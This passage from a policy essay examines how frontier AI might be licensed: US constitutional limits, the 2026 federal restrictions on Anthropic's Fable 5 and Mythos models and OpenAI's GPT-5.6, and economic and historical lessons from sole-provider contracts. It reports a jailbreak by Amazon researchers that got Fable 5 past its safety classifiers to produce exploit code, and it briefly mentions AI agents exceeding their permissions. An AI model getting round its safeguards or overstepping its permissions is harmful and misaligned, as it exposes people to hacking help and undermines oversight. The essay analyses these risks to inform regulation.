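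Expiry would return the burden to the developer, but the Act weakens this effect. If the holder of a federal licence for a continuing activity applies for renewal on time, the old licence stays valid until the agency decides. A two-year AI licence could therefore outlast its term, as Indian Point's did. Congress could write an exception, such as letting the old licence continue for at most 90 days and only for models that officials had already reviewed.

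Courts can overturn an agency decision that is arbitrary or that ignores important evidence. Whether outsiders can challenge a decision depends on the statute. In *NRC v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court held that Texas and a landowner could not challenge a nuclear waste licence in court, because they had not been parties to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's proceeding. If Congress wants independent scientists or the public to be able to contest an AI licence, it should give them a way to join the licensing proceeding early.

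The Fifth Amendment protects a licence holder from losing its licence without due process. This does not rule out emergency action. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), which concerned a racehorse trainer, the Supreme Court accepted suspension before a full hearing but required a prompt one afterwards. The amendment also protects trade secrets as property. Under *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a government can demand them as a condition of approving a product if the company knows in advance how officials may use them. An AI law should therefore specify who can see a developer's submissions.

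Political independence may be harder to secure. The commissioners ControlAI proposes would serve staggered terms. But since 2025 the Supreme Court has let President Trump remove members of several commissions that Congress had tried to protect, at least while the removed members' lawsuits continued.

The First Amendment creates the most uncertainty, because courts are very suspicious of laws that require people to get permission before they speak. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that officials who license films must decide quickly, carry the burden of proof and obtain a prompt ruling from a judge. If those rules applied to AI models, the regulator would have to prove that a model was unsafe to block its release, and the developer would not have to prove that it was safe.

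It is unclear whether First Amendment protections apply to AI models. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. That reasoning may not extend to model weights, which are billions of numbers that people rarely read. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech, though the case was at an early stage. Rules on securing a data centre or keeping agents off other companies' computers would be the easiest to defend, since they govern conduct. A ban on publishing weights would be harder to defend, and refusing a licence because of the political views in a model's output would probably be struck down.

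## What happened when the US government held back AI models in 2026?

Between spring and July 2026, federal officials limited or delayed the release of leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and caused Anthropic to withdraw one that the public was already using. They did this without a licensing law. They used a binding legal power only once, and otherwise made requests, which the companies followed.

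| Step in 2026 | Legal power | Criterion | Who decided | What the developer had to do | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring: request about Mythos | None | None published | White House | Give no more organisations access | None, but it could refuse |
| 2 June: Executive Order 14409 | President's authority over federal agencies | Classified test of cyber capability | Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) | Nothing, unless it opts in | None under the order |
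| 12 June: order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export controls | National security, without details | Commerce Department | Keep out all foreign nationals | Very limited |
| 26 June: request about GPT-5.6 | None | None published | Trump administration | Start with a small group of partners | None, but it could refuse |
| August: review framework | Executive Order 14409 | Unpublished | NSA director, for which models count | Unpublished, though officially voluntary | None under the order |

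### The request about Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous to release broadly and gave it to roughly 50 organisations.

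The White House then asked Anthropic not to widen access. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, gives two apparent reasons. Officials worried that the model's hacking skills would reach the wrong people, and that Anthropic didn't have enough computing power to serve both the government and more customers. The second reason has little to do with safety, because it concerns the government's own access to the model.

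No law allowed the White House to block the expansion, and officials had no set threshold for doing so. Anthropic could in theory have refused, but its relations with the government were already bad. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company sought to keep the models out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In March, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a designation it is challenging in court.

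The request at most delayed the expansion. On 2 June Anthropic announced that it would give Mythos to about 200 organisations, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*.

### What the executive order set up

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 the same day. Its text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to create two things. One was a classified test of how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations. The NSA's director would use it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The other was a voluntary framework that lets a developer do three things:

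- Ask whether an unreleased model is covered.
- Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it.
- Work with the government to choose those partners.

The order gives officials no power to stop a release. Under section 3(c), this part of the order can't be read as authorizing mandatory licensing. Under section 5(c), no one can use the order to enforce a right against the government, so a developer couldn't rely on it to contest a decision that its model was covered. Earlier drafts went further. One would have made the reviews mandatory, and a later one allowed 90 days for them. The final order's test covers only cyber capability, while Amodei's proposed law would also cover biological weapons and loss of control.

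The developers initially welcomed the order. Anthropic called it an important step. On the same day, OpenAI went further and proposed mandatory testing of the most powerful models by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*.

Others doubted that the scheme would stay voluntary. Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, notes that a developer can't know whether a secret test covers its model unless it approaches the government. Taking part could also become a commercial advantage, because the government helps decide who gets a new model first. The order contains no criteria for this choice, so a company on bad terms with the administration has reason to worry. Developers could instead ignore a framework that nobody can enforce, but Reddy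 thinks this unlikely after the events of June.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners could use it to defend software. Fable 5 was for everyone, so Anthropic added classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for dangerous help with hacking.

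Three days later, at 5:21 pm Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. It barred all foreign nationals from using both models, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

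Anthropic dates the letter 12 June, and the government's withdrawal notice confirms this by referring to "the June 12 letter". The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution* dates it 13 June. The letter required a licence to export either model or to give a foreigner access to it inside the United States. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known use of export controls of its kind.

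Export controls left Anthropic little room to appeal. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main source of the department's powers, exempts their use from most of the Administrative Procedure Act. The department therefore didn't have to give Anthropic the usual notice and chance to correct the problem, and Anthropic couldn't ask a court to overturn the order as arbitrary. Anthropic could still have asked the department to reconsider, or sued, arguing that the order was unconstitutional or beyond the department's powers. It had an arguable case, because letting a foreigner question a model that stays on an American server is not obviously an export. Anthropic chose to comply and negotiate.

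A meeting on 15 June ended without agreement. On 26 June the department let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that work with the government had "yielded significant progress", according to Fortune (2026). He withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. The controls lasted 18 days, though some press reports say two or three weeks, and most users lost access to Fable 5 for about 19 days. Anthropic's foreign partners waited longer for Mythos 5.

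### The security case and Anthropic's objection

Officials acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. Amazon both invests in Anthropic and competes with it, so officials should have checked the report independently, even though nothing suggests that the researchers acted in bad faith.

The government had good reason to take the report seriously. Anthropic had described the underlying model as too dangerous to release without safeguards, so a serious jailbreak could have given many people expert-level help with hacking. A theft or attack is also harder to undo than a few days without a product. Even Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who strongly criticised the intervention, called the administration's security concerns legitimate.

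Anthropic argued that this jailbreak was minor. On 12 June it said that the technique had identified a few simple, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a fuller account from 30 June, adds that in one case Fable 5 also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. But every other model Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, including its small Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which stayed on sale. Anthropic said that if one narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model, no frontier developer could release anything new.

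Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a great deal to gain from the result. Still, another laboratory could easily repeat them, and the right claim to check is that older models could do the same work. If that is true, withdrawing Fable 5 did almost nothing to stop this kind of attack. The government could still have feared that a small weakness in the safeguards would lead to a larger one. Anthropic concedes that someone will probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of dangerous abilities. That fear would justify a short pause for testing, but it applies to every model with similar abilities.

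The order was also poorly matched to the danger. It covered only foreigners, though an American criminal could have used the jailbreak just as easily. Americans lost access too because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreign users. Anthropic knew Mythos 5's few users by name, so a narrower restriction on that model might have been workable from the start. The department accepted something close to one on 26 June.

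Some observers thought that the administration was punishing Anthropic for the Pentagon dispute. Others blamed Anthropic's own warnings. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who said that a company that describes its product as a munition will eventually find a government that believes it. Whether or not the warnings were to blame, other developers will be less candid about their models' dangers if candour brings a ban.

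### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Anthropic does not appear to have been the only developer the government held back. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, which it said was at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because the company had planned to launch the model openly. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

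Accounts differ on who chose the partners. OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government about their participation. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes them as vetted by the federal government, while PYMNTS reports that the administration approved them. The government would have much more control if it could reject partners than if it was only told who they were.

OpenAI could have refused, as Anthropic could have in the spring. The executive order provided no basis for the delay, because the agencies hadn't yet finished the framework. But OpenAI had just seen the Commerce Department shut down a competitor's best models within hours.

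In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, Lee (2026) concluded from the GPT-5.6 decision that Anthropic was the first target of a general policy, not a special case. In September, the White House asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back their next models for testing, which supports his conclusion. But the government treated the two companies differently in June. OpenAI had to delay a launch, which disrupts few people, whereas Anthropic had to withdraw a product that customers had begun to use.

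### Licensing without published requirements

Dean Ball, who co-wrote the case for entity-based regulation with Ramakrishnan, made the best-known criticism in an essay. He now works at OpenAI, one of the companies affected. FAI's *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026) announced the move on 18 June, eight days before the essay appeared, so he was already due to join the company when he published it. He wrote that the essay did not represent OpenAI's views.

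In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, Ball called the arrangement a de facto licensing system in which nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a licence. He also doubted that the government could write good requirements soon. Officials had fired CAISI's new head within days of hiring him, and its remaining staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the crisis. At least some of them were working again by the end of June, because Anthropic says CAISI tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards.

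The administration cleared both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 within two weeks of Ball's prediction that, without a safety standard, it would refuse every request for a general release. It did so before finishing its framework, which strengthens his main complaint, because the next developer couldn't learn from either approval what it would have to show.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* focuses more on abuse of power. The left-leaning think tank warns that, under secret rules, a president could favour a company in which his family had invested, or let only one political party use a new model before an election. It accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model temporarily, but wants Congress to grant that power expressly, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override.

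The think tank claims that the president acted without explicit authority from Congress. That describes the requests fairly, but it fits the order of 12 June less well, because the order used an existing export law, though in a new way. Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a compulsory permit system with no basis in statute. But courts can act only if somebody sues, and a developer that agrees to an informal request has nothing to challenge in court.

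The framework has not resolved these criticisms. The administration met its 1 August deadline but wouldn't disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports one detail, that the framework disclaims any restriction on open models after their release. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters to Britain's AISI, which didn't receive Mythos 5.1 before its release in September.

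The government has legitimate reasons to keep some of this secret. Publishing the exact test questions could help developers train for them, or show attackers which skills the NSA considers most useful. But the government could publish the procedure, the deadlines, the kinds of evidence it accepts and the grounds for refusal without revealing the questions.

### What the restriction cost, and when it should have ended

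The order of 12 June shows that a government can stop a major developer's best model within hours. Customers could cope partly because the order left Anthropic's older models running.

Holding back the models still harmed users. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to "hundreds of millions of people", though the model had been out for only three days, so this probably counts everyone who could have used it, not everyone who did. People who had moved work to it had to go back to a weaker model or switch to a competitor. Organisations that used Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own software lost it for at least two weeks. When Fable 5 returned, its new classifier blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

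Ball argues that delay is expensive for developers because a model earns much of its money in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period lasts four months, 18 days is about 15 per cent of it. Officials should have to record the harm a restriction causes, including who lost access and what they used instead. Otherwise nobody can weigh that harm against the risk the restriction removed.

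The results of the 18 days are harder to judge. Anthropic reports that its new classifier blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time. It also promised the government earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, rapid warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Some of these commitments continued existing work, but others went beyond what the "voluntary" order required. Lutnick explained lifting the restrictions by referring to the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Diversion is the export-control term for goods reaching people who shouldn't have them. He didn't specify how large that risk had been on 12 June, how far it had fallen or what level was acceptable. Without an agreed measure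 of the risk, Anthropic couldn't prove that the models should have come back sooner.

Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it allows, how little effort it takes to use and how easily people can find it. These criteria are sensible, but officials would use the scale to judge the same companies that are writing it. A regulator could adopt the criteria and set its own thresholds for restricting a model and for lifting the restriction.

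Even without a general standard, the letter of 12 June could have included a condition for lifting the controls. For example, the department could have promised to lift them if CAISI confirmed that attackers using the Amazon technique got no more help from Fable 5 than from models already on sale. Testers could probably have checked that in days. If they had found that Fable 5 gave more help, the government would have had a reason for the ban that it could defend in public.

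## What does economics say about contracts with a sole provider?

The US government could make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 within hours, but it couldn't have run the model itself. Governments have long depended in this way on private companies that supply water, electricity or prison places. Economists have studied how to choose such a company and how to make it behave well in situations its contract doesn't cover. Most of this work is about buying services, but it applies to regulation too. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) treats a regulatory policy as a kind of contract. Like most contracts, it is incomplete, because nobody can specify in advance what the company should do in every case.

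### Competing for the right to serve

A town needs only one network of water pipes, and a second would add cost without serving anyone new. Economists call this a natural monopoly. In the 1960s most of them thought the government had to regulate a natural monopolist's price, since the company would otherwise charge too much. Harold Demsetz disagreed in "Why Regulate Utilities?" (1968). He argued, as *Regulation and Administered Contracts Revisited* (Crocker and Masten, 1996) explains, that even if only one company can serve the town, several can compete for the right to do so. The town then awards a franchise, usually an exclusive right to provide the service, to the company that promises the lowest price.

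The MIT lecture slides *Franchise Bidding and CATV* describe how the auction could work. The auctioneer keeps lowering the price that the winner may charge until only one bidder is left. Suppose three companies could cover their costs at $30, $34 and $40 a month. The second company drops out just below $34, so the company with the lowest costs wins and customers pay about $34. With fewer bidders, the gap between the winner's cost and the price is likely to be wider.

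Frontier AI has enough capable companies for such a contest, but there is no exclusive right to award, because several developers serve the same customers at once. A government comes closest to having a sole provider when one company is briefly ahead. Anthropic seemed to be in that position when it announced Mythos in April 2026, although AISI found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about as good at cyberattacks. Bids on safety would also be hard to compare. A town can rank offers of $30 and $34, but if a developer promised to keep its yearly risk of a catastrophe below one in a million, nobody could check whether it had kept its word.

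### What a long contract leaves out

Williamson (1976), in *Franchise Bidding for Natural Monopolies*, replied that such contracts have much more serious problems than Demsetz's supporters had admitted. A utility has to build a network with little use elsewhere, so it wants a contract lasting many years. During that time, costs and technology will change in unforeseen ways. The town and the company therefore need procedures for adjusting prices, auditing costs and settling disputes, which are much of what a regulator does. Victor Goldberg made a similar argument the same year.

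The town could sign short contracts instead and hold a new auction every few years. But the incumbent, the company already providing the service, would have a large advantage. Suppose it costs the incumbent $50 a year to serve each customer, and a better-run challenger could do it for $40. The challenger also has to recover $30 a year per customer for building a new network, so it can't bid below $70. The incumbent has already paid for its network, so it can win with any bid between $50 and $70 despite being less efficient. The town could make the incumbent sell the network to the winner, but the incumbent would have an incentive to overstate its value. Buying the network also wouldn't give the winner the incumbent staff's knowledge of its faults.

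Williamson's main example was Oakland, California, which invited bids for a cable television system in 1970. The city promised a 15-year contract to the company with the lowest monthly fee for basic service, and left the price of extra channels for later negotiation. The city could claim damages or even terminate the contract if the company missed its construction deadlines. According to Crocker and Masten, choosing the winner on the basic fee alone encouraged misleading bids, and the city and the winner then argued about price, quality and delays. Oakland was unable or unwilling to take over the company's equipment and hand it to someone else, so it could only regulate the company or put up with its monopoly.

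In the nineteenth century, American cities signed franchises for gas, electricity and street railways that limited prices, set terms on quality and often ran for 20 to 30 years. According to George Priest's historical research, which Crocker and Masten review, cities first responded to poor performance by writing more detailed contracts. When that failed, they wrote more general ones and had council committees or arbitrators settle the details as they arose. The state commissions that took over in the early 1900s were therefore less of a break with the past than people often suppose.

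Williamson's point about unforeseen change applies even more to frontier AI than to cable television. OpenAI's o1 undermined the assumptions behind a California bill in 2024, and anyone writing a 15-year contract would have even less chance of anticipating what developers will do.

His point about equipment applies less well to AI. A cable under Oakland's streets is useless anywhere else, whereas an AI chip can run any company's models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft already rent computing power to developers, and if one developer lost its licence, they could in principle rent the same machines to another. It would be harder to replace the staff's knowledge of a particular model's faults, or to avoid making customers test a different model.

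A government can also exploit a company that has already invested. Once a company has laid its pipes, officials can cut the price it is allowed to charge, and it can't move the pipes elsewhere. Brian Levy and Pablo Spiller compared telecommunications in several countries and found that private companies kept investing only where political and legal institutions restrained the regulator. By this reasoning, the unexplained order against Fable 5 should have made AI developers more cautious, but there is little sign of that so far. Anthropic's spending on computing rose sharply in the quarter after the order, though much of the increase probably came from earlier commitments.

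### How often towns replaced their cable company

Zupan (1989), in *Cable Franchise Renewals*, looked beyond Oakland for evidence that incumbents exploit their position when a contract ends. Towns replaced their cable company in only seven of 3,516 renewal decisions in the 1980s, or about one in 500.

This figure may mean that towns kept their companies because the service was good enough, or that they were stuck with bad ones. *Contestable Licensing* (Neeman and Orosel, 2004) cites it alongside a 1984 federal law that made it harder to refuse a renewal. Under that law, a town had to show that the company had violated its agreement, and then had to give the company a chance to put things right.

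Zupan tested this by comparing 59 renewed franchises with 66 new ones from the same period. If incumbents were exploiting their position, the renewed contracts should have been worse for the towns. Of the six terms he examined, only the number of channels and the price of the leading pay tier differed significantly. He attributed the similarity to penalty clauses, the towns' bargaining power, the companies' concern for their reputations, and the possibility that a town would take over the service. His samples were small, so he could have missed modest differences.

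Prager (1990), in *Firm Behavior in Franchise Monopoly Markets*, surveyed 221 communities and also found that companies broke their promises somewhat, but not severely. More than a fifth of the communities reported problems such as major disputes, construction delays or mediocre service. Communities were happier with companies that ran more than twenty cable systems, which had more to lose from a bad reputation. They were less happy where companies had competed for the franchise, perhaps because competition encouraged bidders to promise too much. Satisfaction was also lower where officials regulated prices, but Crocker and Masten caution that towns didn't choose their arrangements at random. They add that these studies can't show whether regulation would have done better, because there was so little regulation to compare against.

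Two other findings suggest that Oakland's troubles were avoidable. *Essays in cable television*, a Purdue University dissertation, found that cable companies took less advantage of customers when setting prices if potential competitors already operated nearby. *Competitive Bidding for a Long-term Electricity Distribution Contract* reports that London Underground awarded a thirty-year contract for its power network without running into Oakland's problems.

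The cable evidence is only partly reassuring about AI safety. Cable viewers notice a bad picture the same evening, and the next town can ask them about it, but a developer with poor protection against theft looks just like a careful one until somebody steals a model. Reputation should therefore discipline developers quite well over outages and broken promises to customers, but only weakly over rare disasters.

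In a separate study of cable franchising, Zupan found that towns negotiated extras such as free connections for public buildings, and that subscribers paid for these through higher prices. Officials negotiating with an AI developer could similarly ask for computing power or early access for the government's own use. If they accepted weaker safety conditions in exchange, the public would face more risk.

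### Why a contractor cuts costs too far

Hart and colleagues explain what happens to the parts of quality that a contract can't specify. For example, a company might run a prison for a fixed fee under a contract that covers meals and building codes but can't fully specify how good the guards must be. If the company finds a way to hire cheaper guards, it can do so without the government's approval and keep all the savings. If it finds a way to make the prison safer, it has to persuade the government to pay for the change, and in the model the two sides split the gain equally. The company therefore puts too little effort into improving quality and too much into cutting costs.

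A simple example shows how much damage this can do, though Hart and colleagues use general functions rather than these specific ones. Suppose the company spends effort worth e on cutting costs. This saves the company 4√e but lowers the value of the service to the public by 2√e.

The company ignores the loss of quality and maximises its saving minus the cost of its effort, 4√e − e. A little more effort saves 2/√e per unit and costs 1 per unit, so the company stops when 2/√e = 1, which gives e = 4. With the loss of quality included, the net benefit to society is 4√e − 2√e − e, or 2√e − e. That is highest when 1/√e = 1, which gives e = 1.

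| Effort on cutting costs | Savings | Loss of quality | Company's gain (savings minus effort) | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | 1 | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 12 | 6 | 3 | −3 |

When the company raises its effort from 1 to 4, it gains 1 and the public loses another 2. Society's net gain falls from 1 to 0, even though the company hasn't broken its contract.

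If the government ran the prison itself, the manager would need permission for each cut. The manager and the government would bargain over the net benefit, 2√e, and the manager would get at most half of it. With a half share, the manager would choose e = 0.25, for a net gain of 0.75. That is better than the contractor's result but below the best possible, because a manager who keeps only half the benefit doesn't try hard enough. A manager the government could easily replace would get a smaller share and make less effort. In the full model, private provision is therefore always cheaper, but its quality can be higher or lower. Hart and colleagues favour public provision when cutting costs does a lot of damage and new ideas for improving quality matter little. They think this probably describes prisons, especially maximum-security ones.

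Much of this applies to frontier AI. A developer can save money by shortening its tests, having fewer people read the records of what its agents did, or postponing security work, and a regulator would struggle to specify how much testing, review or security work is enough. Under the American state laws, the developer is in an even stronger position than the prison company because it writes most of the terms itself in its safety framework and can later weaken them.

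But Hart and colleagues assume that each cut saves at least as much as the public loses in quality, and this may well be false for AI. If a developer saves $10 million by skipping some tests, and this raises the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by 1 in 10,000, the expected harm is $100 million, ten times the saving. If the loss of quality in the earlier example is 6√e instead of 2√e, the best level of effort is zero, because every cut does more harm than good. The company still chooses e = 4, since its own calculation hasn't changed, and society loses 8.

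Competition solves the problem only when customers can judge quality and easily switch suppliers, so that a company that cuts quality too far has to lower its price or lose business. Hart and colleagues expect this to work better for schools than for hospitals, because patients often can't tell when a hospital has skimped on their care. Similarly, AI customers often can't tell when a developer has skimped on preventing catastrophes. Most of the people a catastrophe would harm aren't the developer's customers, so they can't put pressure on it by switching to a competitor.

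Public ownership isn't an obvious answer either, because AI safety badly needs new ideas and the model predicts that public employees have weaker reasons to produce them. A regulator could leave the developer privately owned and take over just one of the owner's rights, by requiring approval before the developer reduces certain safeguards. In the example, a company that needed approval and had to share the net benefit would behave like the public manager and choose e = 0.25. But this works only if officials can recognise a harmful cut, and many cuts would consist of tests that the developer never ran.

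Hart and colleagues also discuss why no country would sell its nuclear weapons to a contractor. If the government suspects a general of treason, it can dismiss him at once. With a contractor, it would have to wait for a clear breach of contract, which might be too late. This is a good argument for letting an AI regulator suspend a dangerous activity on reasonable suspicion, before it can prove a violation.

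### Can the threat of replacement protect quality?

Neeman and Orosel look for a way to protect quality that everyone can see but nobody can prove in court. A town may know that its cable company does shoddy repairs, for example, yet lack the evidence to cancel the franchise. Under their scheme, which they call contestable licensing, the company keeps its licence until somebody outbids it:

1. The incumbent provides good or bad service for a period, and the regulator and potential rivals see which.
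2. A rival may offer to buy the licence.
3. The incumbent may make a counter-offer, and the higher bidder gets the licence and pays what it bid.
4. If the bids are equal, the regulator lets the incumbent keep the licence after good service and gives it to the rival after bad service.

The threat of replacement depends mostly on the rule for equal bids. After bad service, a rival can bid the full value of the licence, and the incumbent can win only by paying more than the licence is worth. After good service, the incumbent only has to match the rival's bid, so the rival doesn't make one because it would waste the cost of preparing it. A company that keeps providing good service therefore keeps its licence indefinitely. If the threat worked perfectly, no company would be replaced, so the low number of replacements in cable television doesn't by itself show that the threat failed.

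The licence must also be valuable enough to be worth keeping. Let H be the yearly profit from good service, L the higher yearly profit from bad service, and r the interest rate. If the company would lose its licence after one bad year, it provides good service when

H / r > L / (1 + r)

Suppose a town's sole provider can make a profit of $100 million a year from good service or $300 million a year from bad service, and the interest rate is 10 per cent. If the town would replace the company after one bad year, that year is worth about $273 million today, while good service for ever is worth $1 billion, so the company provides good service. But if the town needed five years to replace it, five bad years would be worth about $1.14 billion, and the company would do better by providing bad service. The threat of replacement also fails if competition reduces the profit from good service too far.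 At $20 million a year, good service for ever would be worth only $200 million, less than one bad year.

Neeman and Orosel's scheme works only if the rival has the same technology as the incumbent, can see the incumbent's quality and has the money to match its bid. The rival must also judge an incumbent only by its performance, because a favoured company that rivals never challenged could provide bad service for ever. To stop the incumbent's past investment from giving it an advantage, either the winner pays the loser the estimated value of its equipment, or the state or a separate company owns the equipment and leases it out. Neeman and Orosel admit that in some industries the cost of equipment that nobody else can use may make the scheme unworkable.

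Frontier AI meets some of these conditions. Several developers have models of similar ability, and cloud companies already own many of the data centres. But a shortage of computing power could delay a takeover by a rival, and the example shows how quickly delay weakens the threat. Rivals also have reasons to be lenient with each other. For example, Amazon and Google compete with Anthropic but also own part of it.

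The hardest condition to meet is that rivals and officials can observe quality. Even METR, which had unusually good access to Anthropic, had to leave out much of its best evidence when it published. The scheme can still work with imperfect information, but the regulator then has to leave the company a larger profit, because a careful company will sometimes lose its licence by mistake and so has less reason to take care. If officials can barely tell a safe developer from a reckless one, no realistic profit would be enough to make the company careful.

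Replacement also comes only after a period of bad service. With cable television, that means a year of poor pictures for viewers. An AI regulator could reasonably use the threat of replacement against faults that it can see early and that do limited harm, such as agents that repeatedly exceed their permissions. But the threat would offer little protection if a developer's first serious failure might be a catastrophe.

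## How have governments fared with sole providers, and how far does the comparison with AI hold?

Governments often depend on a supplier they can't easily replace. Britain's Ministry of Defence deals with this by inspecting its suppliers' costs. Britain's state-owned Post Office kept extending a computer contract it wanted to leave. NASA paid two companies to do the same job and still came to depend on one of them.

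### Open books in British defence contracts

Only BAE Systems builds Britain's nuclear submarines and only Rolls-Royce makes their reactors, so the Ministry of Defence can't seek competing bids for either. In many years, about half of its procurement spending goes on contracts awarded without competition.

In the 1960s the electronics company Ferranti agreed to supply equipment for the Bloodhound missile at a price based on estimated costs. Its actual costs were much lower, and it made a profit of more than 80 per cent on them. After an inquiry it repaid £4.25 million. From 1968 a voluntary agreement between government and industry gave officials access to contractors' actual costs. Parliament replaced this with binding rules in the Defence Reform Act 2014, which covers most non-competitive defence contracts worth £5 million or more.

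The rules fix how the two sides calculate a price:

price = allowable costs × (1 + profit rate)

A cost is allowable only if it is appropriate, reasonable and attributable to the contract, and the contractor must show this if the ministry asks. Each year a public body, the Single Source Regulations Office, recommends a baseline profit rate from the profits of companies that do comparable work, a form of yardstick comparison. Officials then adjust the rate, for example for the risk that costs will overrun. The baseline fell from 10.6 per cent in 2015–16 to 6.81 per cent in 2018–19, which saved the taxpayer about £3.8 million per £100 million of costs. It then rose above 8 per cent.

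Contractors must report their expected and actual costs, quarterly for the largest contracts, and the ministry can fine those that don't. When a contract ends, the ministry seldom has another bidder, but it knows what the work cost. Ministers expected the rules to save about £200 million a year, but the actual saving is hard to establish because nobody knows what prices the ministry would have agreed without them.

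The formula's obvious weakness is that profit rises with cost. At a rate of 8 per cent, a contractor that persuades officials to accept costs of £120 million instead of £100 million earns £9.6 million instead of £8 million. Open books also don't show whether a submarine is well built. An AI regulator could use similar reports to see how much a developer spends on safety, but it would still need its own experts to judge the results.

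### The Post Office and Horizon

In 1996 Britain's Post Office and Benefits Agency ordered a system to pay welfare benefits by card and computerise post office counters. They chose ICL, a British computer company that Fujitsu controlled. The National Audit Office, which audits the government, later reported that ICL's bid had ranked last of three on eight of eleven technical and management criteria. But ICL had accepted more of the financial risk than its rivals would. The government cancelled the benefit card in 1999, and the Post Office kept the rest of the system, called Horizon.

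During acceptance tests that year, Horizon produced unexplained discrepancies in branch accounts. The Post Office accepted it anyway, with a promise of fixes. The contract set service levels, such as how quickly Fujitsu had to respond to faults, but these didn't show whether the accounts were right. To check a disputed account, the Post Office had to ask Fujitsu for the detailed transaction records, and it had to pay extra for requests beyond the contract's yearly limit.

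When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office demanded it from the sub-postmasters who ran the branches, and prosecuted many of them. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon evidence. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause such shortfalls and that its original version had not been "remotely robust".

The Post Office tried several times to leave Fujitsu, which supplies Horizon, its branch computer system. In the mid-2010s it hired IBM to build a replacement, then abandoned the project. It later dropped a plan to move Horizon to Amazon's data centres. Its next replacement was supposed to cost £180 million, but the forecast rose to £1.1 billion and the system fell years behind schedule. Each time, the Post Office had to go back to Fujitsu. The contract was due to end in March 2023, but extensions took it to 2024, 2025 and then 2026. The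 Post Office paid about £95 million to keep Horizon for the first two of those extra years. In January 2024 Fujitsu promised to stop bidding for new government work while a public inquiry continued, but the Post Office still couldn't run its branches without Horizon.

### Two suppliers for NASA's astronauts

After the last space shuttle flight in 2011, NASA could reach the International Space Station only by buying seats from Russia. Over the years the price of a seat rose from about $21 million to about $86 million. In 2014 NASA gave fixed-price contracts to two American companies, Boeing and SpaceX, hoping to have both flying by 2017.

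| | Boeing | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum value of the 2014 contract | $4.2 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Price per seat, as NASA's inspector general estimated in 2019 | $90 million | $55 million |
| First flight with a crew | June 2024 | May 2020 |
| Regular crew missions launched by the end of 2025 | 0 | 11 |

NASA required the companies to carry four astronauts with at most a 1 in 270 chance of losing the crew. It paid them as they reached agreed milestones, reviewed their designs, and required test flights before it would certify either spacecraft. It couldn't measure a 1 in 270 risk from a few flights, so it relied on models. In 2018 the US Government Accountability Office found that NASA had no consistent way to calculate this risk, so different parts of the agency could reach different answers about the same spacecraft.

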